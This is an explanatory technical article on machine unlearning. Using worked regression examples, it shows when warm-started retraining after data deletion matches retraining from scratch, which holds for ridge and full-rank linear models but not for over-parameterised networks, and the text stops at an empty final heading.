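# Why warm-starting retraining after data deletion gives exact unlearning for convex regression but not for over-parameterised neural networks

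## Deletion, retraining and what exact unlearning requires

Machine unlearning is the removal of particular training samples' influence from a trained model. The sure way to do it is to discard the model and train a new one on the remaining data. But large models can take weeks to train, as Ginart, Guan and colleagues note in *Making AI Forget You* (2019), and deletion requests may keep coming. A faster alternative is to remove the samples from the training set and continue training the existing model. Because that model already fits most of the data, the extra training should be short, and enough of it should remove the deleted samples' influence. This works perfectly for some models, but it can leave every parameter unchanged in a neural network that fits its training data without error.

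A developer may need to remove samples from a model's training data for several reasons. One is that people withdraw consent. Ginart and colleagues reproduce an email in which UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million participants, tells researchers that some participants no longer want their data used. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give individuals a right to ask for their data to be removed. The developer may also have trained on copyrighted books without a licence, a case that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues discuss in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026). Li, Zhou and colleagues' survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) adds that a developer may want to undo the effect of mislabelled, outdated or maliciously planted samples.

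Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi point out in *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) that erasing a row from a database may keep the sample out of future models but does not remove its influence on the existing model. They also note that information about individual training samples can be extracted from models trained in standard ways.

The *deleted data* are the samples whose influence unlearning must remove, the *retained data* are the rest of the training set, and the *original model* is the one trained on both. A *cold start* is retraining on the retained data from a fresh initialisation that does not depend on the deleted data. A *warm start* is the same retraining, but starting from the original model's parameters.

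### A regression with three samples

Suppose a cleaning firm wants to use the number of rooms to predict how many hours a job will take. It has records of three jobs: one room took 2 hours, two rooms took 3, and three rooms took 9. Its model multiplies the number of rooms by a single parameter $w$, the hours per room. The client with three rooms then asks the firm to delete their record.

The *training loss* measures how badly a model fits its training data, in this case by the average squared error. On the two retained jobs it is

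$$L(w)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w-2)^2+(2w-3)^2\right].$$

A *minimiser* is a parameter setting at which the loss is lowest. The minimiser is $w=2.5$ with all three jobs and $w=1.6$ with the two retained jobs.

*Gradient descent* approaches a minimiser step by step. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step goes a little way in the opposite direction:

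$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. For the two retained jobs the gradient is $5w-8$, and with $\eta=0.1$ every step halves the distance to 1.6. A cold start from 0 passes through 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4. A warm start from the original 2.5 passes through 2.05, 1.825 and 1.7125. Both runs approach 1.6, a value that depends on the retained jobs alone. The 9-hour job affects only the starting point of the warm run, although a little of that survives if training stops early: after ten steps the warm start is still about 0.0009 too high.

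What makes this work is the shape of the loss. A function is *convex* if the straight line joining any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. Gradient descent on a convex loss cannot get stuck in a local dip, but the lowest part of the graph may be flat, with many minimisers side by side. *Strong convexity* rules that out. In a rearranged version of the definition that Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) use in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, a loss $\ell$ is $\mu$-strongly convex, for some $\mu>0$, when any two parameter settings $a$ and $b$ satisfy

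$$\ell(b)-\left[\ell(a)+\nabla\ell(a)^{\top}(b-a)\right]\ \ge\ \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|b-a\|^2.$$

The expression in square brackets is the height at $b$ of the tangent at $a$, so the condition requires the graph to rise above each of its tangents at least as fast as a parabola. The gradient is zero at a minimiser, so any other setting has a strictly higher loss, and the minimiser is unique. The cleaning firm's retained loss has $\mu=5$.

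When the data do not make the loss strongly convex, the usual solution is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss. The most common penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ with $\lambda>0$, makes any convex loss strongly convex. Linear regression with this penalty is called *ridge regression*.

Suppose the firm uses a richer model that adds a personal adjustment $v_i$ for each past client $i$ to the shared rate $w$. The prediction for that client is then $w$ times the number of rooms plus $v_i$. New clients get no adjustment. The model has four parameters but only three training samples, and for any value of $w$, the three adjustments can be set to bring the loss to zero. A model with enough parameters to fit all its training data in many ways is *over-parameterised*, and each parameter setting that fits every sample exactly is an *interpolating solution*. Gradient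 descent from a start of all zeros ends at the interpolating solution with $w=7/3$ and adjustments of $-1/3$, $-5/3$ and $2$ hours for the three clients.

### Why low loss on the retained data is not enough

Deletion could be defined as successful once the model minimises the loss on the retained data. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) comes close to this definition. Its text describes exact unlearning as finding the parameters of a model trained from scratch without the deleted data, but its formula requires only that those parameters minimise the retained loss. The text and the formula agree only if that loss has a unique minimiser.

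In the richer cleaning model, warm and cold starts can give very different predictions. After the third client's record is deleted, the original model still predicts the other two jobs exactly. Its retained loss and gradient are both zero, so it already satisfies the formula and a warm start leaves it unchanged. A cold start from zero also reaches zero loss, but at $w=4/3$, with adjustments of $2/3$, $1/3$ and $0$. For a new client with three rooms, the cold-started model predicts 4 hours and the warm-started one predicts 7. The 3-hour difference comes entirely from the deleted record, and the warm-started model's parameters still include the departed client's adjustment of 2 hours.

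*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) makes this objection in general form. An original model that interpolates all the data also minimises the loss on the retained data, so accepting any minimiser means accepting a model that can reveal information about the deleted data. The paper proposes choosing the least complex model that fits the retained data, for example the one with the smallest parameter vector. In the cleaning example, the cold start from zero finds this model. For networks in general, retraining from a cold start may find a different one, and most of the literature uses retraining as the reference.

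### Exact unlearning and two weaker standards

*Exact unlearning* means producing what a cold start on the retained data would have produced. For a deterministic procedure, with a fixed initialisation and a fixed order of samples, this means the same parameters. For a randomised procedure it means the same probability distribution over parameters. If $M$ is the model after the deletion procedure and $R$ is the cold-started model, the requirement is

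$$\Pr[M\in E]=\Pr[R\in E]\quad\text{for every set } E \text{ of parameter settings.}$$

Ullah, Mai and colleagues state both versions in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021), and Ginart and colleagues give the distributional one. Neural networks need the distributional version because their training randomises both the initial parameters and the order in which small batches of samples enter the gradient steps. Two cold starts on identical data therefore produce different networks. If exact unlearning required matching one particular retrained network, even a cold start would fail.

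A cold start meets the definition trivially because, as *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) observes, it makes no use of the original model. The open question is whether a method that needs less computation also meets it. Ullah and colleagues require a match in both the parameters and any saved state, such as intermediate results kept to speed up later deletions. Neel and colleagues treat the match in saved state as a separate and stronger condition, since a firm could publish a model that no longer depends on the deleted data while privately keeping one that does.

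The definition covers every dataset and every permitted deletion because a single case can mislead in either direction. Suppose the firm's third job had been five rooms in 8 hours. The one-parameter model would then have had $w=1.6$ with or without that job, and leaving the model unchanged would have been correct. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Jia and colleagues show, for standard models and datasets, that swapping the batches containing a given sample for others with nearly identical gradients can produce nearly the same network. They conclude that inspecting the parameters cannot prove a deletion, and that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms. This is a strong argument against judging a deletion by one parameter vector. It seems weaker against the distributional definition, which already compares two procedures,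 but an outsider still has no easy way to check which procedure the firm ran.

*Certified unlearning* relaxes the equality. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues introduced the notion in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), borrowing from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person. It asks that

$$\Pr[M\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in E]+\delta$$

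for every $E$, and the same with $M$ and $R$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0$ this is exact unlearning of the model's parameters. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Closeness in parameters alone does not give this guarantee. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each sample has its own weight, which is zero if the sample was never in the training set. Even a tiny nonzero weight left after deletion reveals that the sample was there. In the cleaning firm's richer model, an adjustment of 0.001 hours for the third client would be just as revealing, because a cold start from zero leaves it at exactly zero. Certified methods therefore add enough random noise to mask the remaining difference. Neel and colleagues warm-start from the previous model, take a few gradient steps to bring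 it provably near the minimiser, and then add Gaussian noise.

The relaxation mainly saves computing time. For smooth strongly convex losses, Regehr and colleagues prove that retraining from scratch achieves the best possible accuracy, up to a factor that depends on the loss, until $\varepsilon$ reaches about the number of parameters. The guarantee is then very weak, since the bound for a model with 100 parameters would be around $e^{100}$.

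A different relaxation requires only that the two models' predictions agree closely. Yu, He and colleagues call this "retrain equivalence" in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), and require the average squared distance between the predictions on a test set to stay below a tolerance. This is easier to measure than a distribution over millions of parameters, and it may be all that a user of the model cares about, but it can miss information left in the parameters. If the departed client's 2-hour adjustment is put back into the cold-started cleaning model, every prediction for a new client stays the same. The distance on a test set of new clients is therefore zero, yet anyone who opens the parameter file can read the adjustment.

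None of these standards requires the model to get the deleted samples wrong. A cold-started network may classify a deleted photograph of a cat correctly because it was trained on other cats, and if it does, the unlearned model should too, as Triantafillou and colleagues stress. Exact unlearning also doesn't keep the deleted data secret from someone who saw the model before and after. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which the "model" is the sum of everyone's numbers. Subtracting Alice's number is a perfect deletion, but anyone who has both sums can calculate her number. The paper also shows that a deletion can expose other people. When Alice withdraws from a dataset whose exact median is public, the new median may be someone else's value that was not visible before.

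### When a warm start is enough

Warm-started retraining gives exact unlearning when the training objective on the retained data has a single minimiser and the optimiser reaches it. The original model's parameters then affect only how long training takes. Ridge regression meets this condition, and so does full-rank linear regression, in which the retained samples determine every parameter. Bae, Ng and colleagues state in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that warm and cold starts share an optimum when the objective is strongly convex, but that this is typically not guaranteed for neural networks. They call the difference between the two optima the *warm-start gap*. An over-parameterised multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers with a nonlinear function between them, usually has many interpolating solutions. If the original model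 is one of them, it also has zero loss on the retained data, so the gradient vanishes and warm-started retraining stays at a solution that the deleted data helped to select. Ash and Adams report a related contrast for models that gain data in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). Warm starts are widely used and highly successful on convex problems, but in their image-classification experiments, warm-started networks generally did worse on new images than freshly initialised ones, despite reaching similar training losses.

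## Checking whether retraining has a single solution

A warm start gives exact unlearning only if the objective has a unique minimiser on the retained data, the optimiser reaches that minimiser from any starting point, and the objective itself does not depend on the deleted data.

Let $F(w;D_r)$ be the objective, where $D_r$ is the retained data. If $F$ is built only from $D_r$, its unique minimiser $w^*(D_r)$ depends only on the retained data. The optimiser reaches that point whether it starts from the original model's parameters (a warm start) or from a fresh initialisation (a cold start), so both give the same final parameters. This holds however many samples the developer deletes and however strongly they shaped the original model. It also holds under random initialisation and random batch order, because every run ends at the same point.

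The argument fails if any one of the conditions is missing. The cleaning firm's richer model has many minimisers, and warm and cold starts led to predictions of 7 and 4 hours for the same new client. The one-parameter model has a unique minimiser at 1.6, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.4 instead of 0.1 never reaches it. Each step moves the parameter to the same distance on the other side of the minimiser, so a warm start alternates forever between 2.5 and 0.7, and a cold start between 0 and 3.2. The failure is harder to notice when the deleted sample influenced the objective, for instance through the choice of a penalty, because warm and cold starts then produce the same model, which still depends on the deleted sample.

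### Linear regression needs full column rank

For linear regression, the *design matrix* $X$ has one row per retained sample and one column per parameter, and the vector $y$ holds the target values. The loss $\tfrac12\|Xw-y\|^2$ has zero gradient when

$$X^{\top}X\,w=X^{\top}y.$$

This equation has exactly one solution if $X^{\top}X$ is invertible, which requires $X$ to have *full column rank*, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is lower, there is a non-zero vector $v$ with $Xv=0$. Moving the parameters along $v$ changes no prediction on the retained data, so $v$ is an *unconstrained direction*, and gradient descent does not change the parameters' component along it.

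The same check can be done with the eigenvalues of $X^{\top}X$, which measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. The smallest eigenvalue is the constant $\mu$ in the definition of strong convexity, and it must be above zero for retraining to have a single solution. In the one-parameter cleaning model, $X$ is the column $(1,2)$, so the only eigenvalue is $X^{\top}X=5$ and the model passes. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that the rank of $X^{\top}X$ cannot exceed the number of samples, so a model with more parameters than retained samples always has a zero eigenvalue and fails.

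Convexity alone does not guarantee a single solution, because the squared error of a linear model is convex for any dataset, including the one on which the richer cleaning model gave two different answers.

A deletion can also destroy full rank. Suppose the firm's model has a rate per room $w$ and an extra $u$ hours for jobs that include cleaning an oven, and that only the three-room job included one. With all three jobs the design matrix is

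$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has full column rank, and the original model is $w=1.6$, $u=4.2$. After the deletion the oven column contains only zeros. The retained jobs still determine $w$, but any value of $u$ fits them equally well. A cold start from zero ends with $u=0$, while a warm start keeps $u=4.2$. For a new three-room job with an oven, the cold-started model predicts 4.8 hours. The warm-started model predicts 9, which is exactly the deleted record.

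A non-zero training loss does not show that retraining has a single solution, so the rank still needs checking. The oven model cannot fit both retained jobs exactly, yet it has infinitely many minimisers. It is an exception to Block and colleagues' description of the training loss as having a unique minimiser whenever the model cannot fit all the data.

For a single deletion, the developer can run the check before deleting anything. The *leverage* of sample $i$ is

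$$h_i=x_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is its row and $X$ still contains all the data. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far a sample's own target value determines the model's prediction for it. *Heteroskedasticity-robust inference in linear regression models with many covariates* (2018) uses the fact that the least-squares estimate without sample $i$ exists as long as $h_i$ is below 1. The three cleaning jobs have leverages of 0.2, 0.8 and 1, so only the deletion of the three-room job causes trouble. Individual leverages are not enough when several samples go at once. If two jobs had included an oven, each could have a leverage below 1, but deleting both would still leave the oven column empty. In that case the developer should recompute the rank of the retained matrix.

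### A squared penalty always gives a unique minimiser

The ridge penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ replaces $X^{\top}X$ with $X^{\top}X+\lambda I$. For any direction $v$ of length 1,

$$v^{\top}(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)v=\|Xv\|^2+\lambda\ \ge\ \lambda,$$

so no eigenvalue is below $\lambda$. Ridge regression therefore passes for every dataset and after every deletion, even with more parameters than samples. In the oven model, the penalty is the only part of the retained objective that involves $u$, and it pulls $u$ to zero from any start, although slowly if $\lambda$ is small.

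The same holds for *logistic regression*, a linear model that predicts which of two classes a sample belongs to, because its loss is also convex. Guo and colleagues' certified method relies on this uniqueness and covers any differentiable convex loss with such a penalty.

Many implementations leave the intercept, the model's constant term, out of the penalty. Ridge regression still has a unique minimiser as long as at least one sample is retained. For logistic regression, the retained data must contain both classes. If the deletion removes the last sample of one class, the loss keeps falling as the intercept grows in magnitude, and there is no minimiser.

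The *lasso* penalises the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead of their squares, so its penalty adds no curvature. If two columns of $X$ are identical, a positive weight can be split between them in any proportion without changing the objective. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that the solution is unique if the columns are in *general position*, a condition that rules out such coincidences. Features with a continuous joint distribution satisfy it with probability one, but counts and yes-or-no features, such as the number of rooms or whether there is an oven, may not.

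### Logistic regression on separable data

Without a penalty, logistic regression may have no minimiser at all. If $y_i=\pm1$ is the class of sample $i$, the loss is

$$L(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i w^{\top}x_i}\right).$$

The data are *linearly separable* if some $w$ classifies every sample correctly, with $y_i w^{\top}x_i>0$ for all $i$. Scaling up that $w$ lowers every term of the loss, so the loss approaches zero as $w$ grows but never reaches it.

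The minimiser is finite and unique only if no non-zero $w$ satisfies $y_i w^{\top}x_i\ge 0$ for every retained sample. A linear-programming solver can test this. The condition requires the data matrix to have full column rank, because otherwise some non-zero $w$ would make every product zero. It also excludes partly separable data, where some direction classifies part of the data correctly and leaves the rest on the boundary. Each sample contributes one inequality, so deleting samples removes constraints on $w$. A deletion can therefore make data that passed the check fail it, but cannot make data that failed it pass.

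Gradient descent on separable data nevertheless approaches a single direction. The *margin* of a classifier is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training sample, and one direction of $w$ makes the margin as large as possible. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that from any starting point, with a small enough step size, the parameters after $t$ steps are

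$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction and, for almost all datasets, $\rho(t)$ stays bounded. As the parameters grow, the samples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient, and the starting point accounts for a shrinking share of $w$. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to any constant step size. For partly separable data, *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018) shows that gradient descent also follows a unique path fixed by the data.

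A warm start therefore loses the deleted sample's influence on the direction of $w$, which alone decides the class the model predicts. But this happens very slowly. The distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Suppose every retained sample has $y_i x_i=(1,0)$ and the deleted sample left the second weight at 2. With a step size of 1, the first weight grows roughly like $\log t$ and the second never changes. The second weight is still 29% of the first after 1,000 steps and 14% after a million. The training loss is a poor measure of how much influence remains, because it falls much faster, in proportion to $1/t$.

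Warm-starting is not exact unlearning here, because a cold start from zero leaves the second weight at zero. Soudry and colleagues show that $\rho(t)$ usually converges if the samples nearest the boundary span the data. If those samples also determine every parameter, the limit does not depend on the starting weights, but the developer would have to check these conditions for each retained dataset.

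Soudry and colleagues report that with AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each parameter, the final direction can depend on the starting point. Convergence to a single direction is also specific to linear models. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) judges unlearned linear classifiers by comparing their direction with that of the unique maximum-margin solution, but two-layer networks have no such single reference. For a linear classifier, the simplest way to ensure a single solution is to add a small squared penalty, provided that the cold start would use it too.

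### Choosing a step size that works from any start

The optimiser must also reach the unique minimiser. For squared error, gradient descent converges from every start if the step size is below $2/L$, where $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. In the one-parameter cleaning model, $L=5$, so a step size of 0.4 fails and any smaller one works.

The curvature of the logistic loss varies, so $L$ is an upper bound on it, equal to the largest eigenvalue of $X^{\top}X/4n$ plus the weight of any squared penalty. A step size below $2/L$ is again safe from any start. The loss is often much flatter near the minimiser, so gradient descent can remain stable there with larger steps. Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, show that this stability is only local. With such steps, gradient descent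 can converge from a nearby start but cycle endlessly from a distant one, even though the minimiser is unique. In one of their experiments, with 12 random samples, four features and a step size of 35, a run that started with every parameter at 100 alternated between two points, while one that started with every parameter at 0.001 cycled through eight. Since warm and cold starts begin in different places, a developer who wants them to agree should calculate $L$ from the retained data and keep the step size below $2/L$.

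The noise from training on small random batches usually keeps the parameters moving around the minimiser. To converge, the step size has to shrink over time, or the last stage of training has to use all the retained data at every step.

### When the deleted data helped to choose the objective

After a developer removes a sample from the training set, the training objective can still depend on that sample if it influenced the choice of penalty. Developers usually set the penalty by *cross-validation*, which trains the model on part of the data with several candidate penalties, tests each on the rest, and keeps the one that predicts best. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, prove that choosing the penalty this way can invalidate an unlearning method's guarantee.

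Their proof uses the example of estimating the mean of $n$ numbers. With $n=10$, nine of the numbers are $-0.1$ and the tenth is 10. Cross-validation chooses between no penalty and an infinite penalty, which forces the estimate to zero. On all ten numbers, it selects the infinite penalty, because the outlier makes the plain average a bad prediction for the others. After the outlier is deleted, retraining with the same penalty gives 0 from any starting point, but repeating the cross-validation on the nine remaining numbers selects no penalty and gives $-0.1$. The gap between these two results shrinks only as $1/n$, while the noise that certified methods add shrinks as $1/n^2$, so the noise does not hide it. Comparing a warm start with a cold start would reveal the problem only if the cold start repeated the cross-validation.

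This example is extreme, so it is less clear how much the problem matters in practice. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) give a milder example, also constructed, in which a classifier trains on 40 synthetic samples. Adding eight outliers changes which regularisation weight gives the best accuracy, so someone who sees the chosen weight could infer whether the outliers were present. They describe such settings as a narrow channel for private information. Suriyakumar and Wilson try four penalties in their experiments, and a choice among four can reveal at most two bits of information.

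The choice of features can retain much more information about the deleted sample. If the cleaning firm added the oven column because the three-room job took so long, the column is a trace of that job, even after ridge regression has brought $u$ to zero. Suriyakumar and Wilson expect leaks through feature selection and exploratory analysis to affect exact unlearning methods too, although they do not prove it. Rescaling features by their average and spread can also leave a trace if the developer calculated those numbers with the deleted sample included. The step size affects only the route to a unique minimiser, so a value tuned on the old data does no harm if the optimiser still converges.

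The direct solution is to repeat every data-dependent choice on the retained data before the warm start, which requires several training runs instead of one. Fixing the penalty in advance, or tuning it on separate data that the deletion does not affect, avoids the extra runs.

Even a penalty fixed in advance can go wrong through its scaling. Guo and colleagues add up the losses of $n$ samples and use the penalty $\frac{\lambda n}{2}\|w\|^2$, so after one deletion the factor $n$ has to become $n-1$. Suppose the cleaning firm applies this formula to its one-parameter model, with half the squared error as each job's loss and $\lambda=0.1$. The minimiser on the two retained jobs is

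$$w=\frac{8}{5+0.1\times 2}\approx 1.538,$$

but if the firm forgets to update the number of jobs from 3 to 2, the warm start converges to $8/5.3\approx1.509$. More training will not remove the difference. If the objective averages the losses instead of adding them, $\lambda$ stays the same after a deletion. The warm start should use whatever penalty a cold start on the smaller dataset would use.

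### The check for each type of model

The verdicts below assume that the optimiser converges and that the deleted data had no part in choosing the objective.

| Model | Check on the retained data | Does a warm start give exact unlearning? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, no penalty | $X$ has full column rank | Yes if it passes; otherwise the result depends on the start |
| Ridge regression | $\lambda>0$ | Yes |
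| Logistic regression with a squared penalty | $\lambda>0$, and both classes remain if the intercept has no penalty | Yes |
| Lasso | Columns of $X$ in general position | Yes if it passes; otherwise the solution may not be unique |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | No non-zero $w$ has $y_i w^{\top}x_i\ge0$ for every sample | Yes if it passes |
| Logistic regression, no penalty, separable data | Fails: no finite minimiser | No; gradient descent recovers only the direction, and slowly |
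| Over-parameterised MLP with zero training loss | Fails: many interpolating solutions | No |

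## Warm-started retraining in linear and ridge regression

If a linear or ridge regression has a single solution on the retained data, the developer can carry out the warm start as follows.

1. Remove the deleted samples' rows from $X$ and $y$. Repeat on the retained data any choice that the deleted samples may have influenced, such as the penalty or the scaling of features.
2. Find the smallest and largest eigenvalues, $\mu$ and $L$, of $H=X^{\top}X+\lambda I$, with $\lambda=0$ for plain linear regression. If $\mu=0$, a warm start will not give exact unlearning.
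3. Choose a step size $\eta$ below $2/L$.
4. Set $w$ to the original model's parameters and repeat the update $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(Hw-X^{\top}y)$.
5. Stop when the length of the gradient $Hw-X^{\top}y$, divided by $\mu$, falls below the acceptable error. Strong convexity guarantees that the remaining distance to the solution is no larger than this.
6. Delete the original model and anything else computed from the deleted samples, including old copies of $X^{\top}X$.

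The updates need only products of $X$ with vectors, so the developer doesn't have to store $H$, which has a row and a column for every parameter. If $H$ is small enough to store, solving $Hw=X^{\top}y$ directly is simpler and leaves only rounding error.

### One deletion from start to finish

Suppose the cleaning firm's three records had been one room in 2 hours, two rooms in 4 hours, and another two rooms in 8 hours. The client with the 8-hour job asks the firm to delete their record. The firm's model is $y=wx$, where $x$ is the number of rooms and $y$ is the number of hours.

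With all three jobs, $X^{\top}X=1+4+4=9$ and $X^{\top}y=2+8+16=26$, so the original model has $w=26/9\approx2.889$. The retained jobs give $w=10/5=2$. Half the sum of squared errors on those two jobs is

$$\tfrac12\left[(w-2)^2+(2w-4)^2\right]=\tfrac52\,(w-2)^2,$$

and its gradient is $5(w-2)$. With a step size of 0.1, each step halves the distance to 2.

| Steps | Warm start | Distance from 2 | Cold start from 0 | Distance from 2 |
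|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8889 | 0.8889 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.4444 | 0.4444 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.2222 | 0.2222 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.0278 | 0.0278 | 1.9375 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 2.0009 | 0.0009 | 1.9980 | 0.0020 |

Both runs approach $w=2$ from opposite sides. The retained loss is zero there, which is not a problem in this case because only one value of the model's single parameter fits these two jobs. The original model does not fit them, so the gradient of the retained loss is nonzero at the warm start.

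### Checking the result with the leave-one-out formula

For least squares, the developer can calculate the retrained parameters without retraining. Let $b$ be the original solution and $X$ the matrix with all the data. The deleted sample $i$ has features $x_i$, target $y_i$, residual $e_i=y_i-x_i^{\top}b$ and leverage $h_i=x_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i$. The solution on the retained data is

$$b_{(i)}=b-\frac{(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

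To derive this, note that the deletion subtracts $x_ix_i^{\top}$ from $X^{\top}X$ and $x_iy_i$ from $X^{\top}y$. Write the new solution as $b-d$. Because $X^{\top}Xb=X^{\top}y$, the equation for the new solution reduces to

$$(X^{\top}X-x_ix_i^{\top})\,d=x_ie_i.$$

Substituting $d=c\,(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i$ turns the left side into $c\,(1-h_i)\,x_i$, so $c=e_i/(1-h_i)$.

For the 8-hour job, the residual is $8-2\times\frac{26}{9}=\frac{20}{9}$ and the leverage is $\frac49$. The correction is

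$$\frac{1}{9}\times2\times\frac{20/9}{5/9}=\frac89,$$

and $\frac{26}{9}-\frac89=2$, the value that both runs were approaching. The fraction $e_i/(1-h_i)$, here 4, is the error that the retrained model makes on the deleted job: it predicts 4 hours and the job took 8.

With $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}$ stored, the correction takes on the order of $d^2$ operations for a model with $d$ parameters, regardless of the number of samples. The developer must also update the stored inverse, because it still depends on the deleted sample's features. When $h_i$ is close to 1, dividing by $1 - h_i$ magnifies rounding errors, and solving again on the retained data is safer.

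Corrections for several deletions do not simply add up. Suppose both two-room clients leave. Adding their separate corrections gives $w\approx2.71$, but the one remaining job requires $w=2$. The correct formula for a deleted set $D$ treats the samples together:

$$b_{(D)}=b-(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X_D^{\top}(I-H_D)^{-1}e_D,\qquad H_D=X_D(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X_D^{\top},$$

where $X_D$ and $e_D$ hold the deleted rows and their residuals.

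In ridge regression, if the objective is $\tfrac12\|Xw-y\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ and $\lambda$ stays the same after the deletion, the only change is to replace $X^{\top}X$ with $X^{\top}X+\lambda I$ everywhere, including in the leverage. With $\lambda=1$, the firm's original solution is $26/10=2.6$. The 8-hour job has a residual of 2.8 and a leverage of 0.4, so the formula gives

$$2.6-\frac{0.2\times2.8}{0.6}\approx1.667,$$

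which matches the direct solution, $10/6$. The ridge leverage is always below 1, so the formula never divides by zero, even with more parameters than samples. If the penalty's weight depends on the number of samples, the formula no longer applies, because the deletion then changes the matrix in every direction instead of only along $x_i$.

The formula also helps when the developer can no longer access most of the retained data. It depends on those data only through $X^{\top}X$ and the original solution, and a subsample is enough to estimate $X^{\top}X$. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, study this situation for squared error. Their method uses the original model, the deleted samples and a small subsample of the retained data, and they prove that its worst-case error has the best possible order given that information. Part of the error comes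 from the unlearning itself and depends on the share of data deleted and on how much the best model for the deleted data differs from the best model for the retained data. The method estimates the retrained model, so the unlearning is not exact.

### How many steps a warm start saves

The halving in the example is a special case of a general rule. Let $w^*$ be the solution on the retained data. The gradient of a quadratic objective at $w$ is $H(w-w^*)$, so one step changes the error $w-w^*$ to $(I-\eta H)(w-w^*)$. After $k$ steps,

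$$w_k-w^*=(I-\eta H)^k\,(w_0-w^*).$$

Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta\lambda_j$. The best fixed step size is $\eta=2/(L+\mu)$, and every step then shrinks the error by at least the factor

$$\gamma=\frac{L-\mu}{L+\mu}.$$

The flattest direction therefore determines how long retraining takes. If the cleaning firm adds an intercept to its model, the eigenvalues of $H$ on the two retained jobs are about 6.85 and 0.146, so $\gamma\approx0.958$. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes 10 steps in the one-parameter model and about 162 with the intercept. The deleted sample's influence also tends to be largest in flat directions, because $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}$ in the leave-one-out formula magnifies components along them.

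Reaching an error of $\tau$ takes about $\ln(\|w_0-w^*\|/\tau)/\ln(1/\gamma)$ steps. The number that a warm start saves is therefore

$$\frac{\ln\left(\|w_0^{\text{cold}}-w^*\|\,/\,\|w_0^{\text{warm}}-w^*\|\right)}{\ln(1/\gamma)},$$

whatever the value of $\tau$. When one of $n$ similar samples is deleted, the warm start is closer by a factor of order $n$, since $X^{\top}X$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the correction shrinks accordingly. The logarithm turns this large advantage into a modest saving.

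Suppose the firm has 500 copies of each retained job, plus the single 8-hour job. The warm start is then 0.0032 from the solution, while the cold start from zero is still 2 away. If the firm adjusts the step size so that each step still halves the error, the warm start saves about 9 steps. With 500,000 copies of each retained job, it saves about 19. Reaching an error of $10^{-9}$ then takes 12 steps instead of 31, and reaching $10^{-15}$ takes 32 instead of 51. The warm start therefore saves a smaller share of the work when the firm wants to remove the deleted job more thoroughly.

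Deleting an unusual sample can make a warm start slower than a cold start. If someone had typed the 8-hour job in as 80 hours, the original model in the three-job example would have had $w\approx18.9$, and the warm start would need about three more steps than the cold start from zero. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* that a single deleted sample can put the warm start arbitrarily far from the new solution, even for a strongly convex loss. Someone could exploit this by submitting extreme samples and then requesting their deletion, so that each request takes a lot of computation.

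Their remedy is to trim the gradients during the original training. At every step, and separately for each parameter, the developer discards the largest and smallest of the samples' gradients and averages the rest. This keeps the original model near the solution on the retained data, even if the deleted samples were extreme. In their test on a synthetic linear regression with 1,000 samples, they shifted the targets of the samples to be deleted by a fixed amount. Unlearning could then be ten times slower after ordinary training than after trimmed training. Trimming affects only the speed, since both versions approach the same solution after the deletion.

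### Stopping early and adding noise

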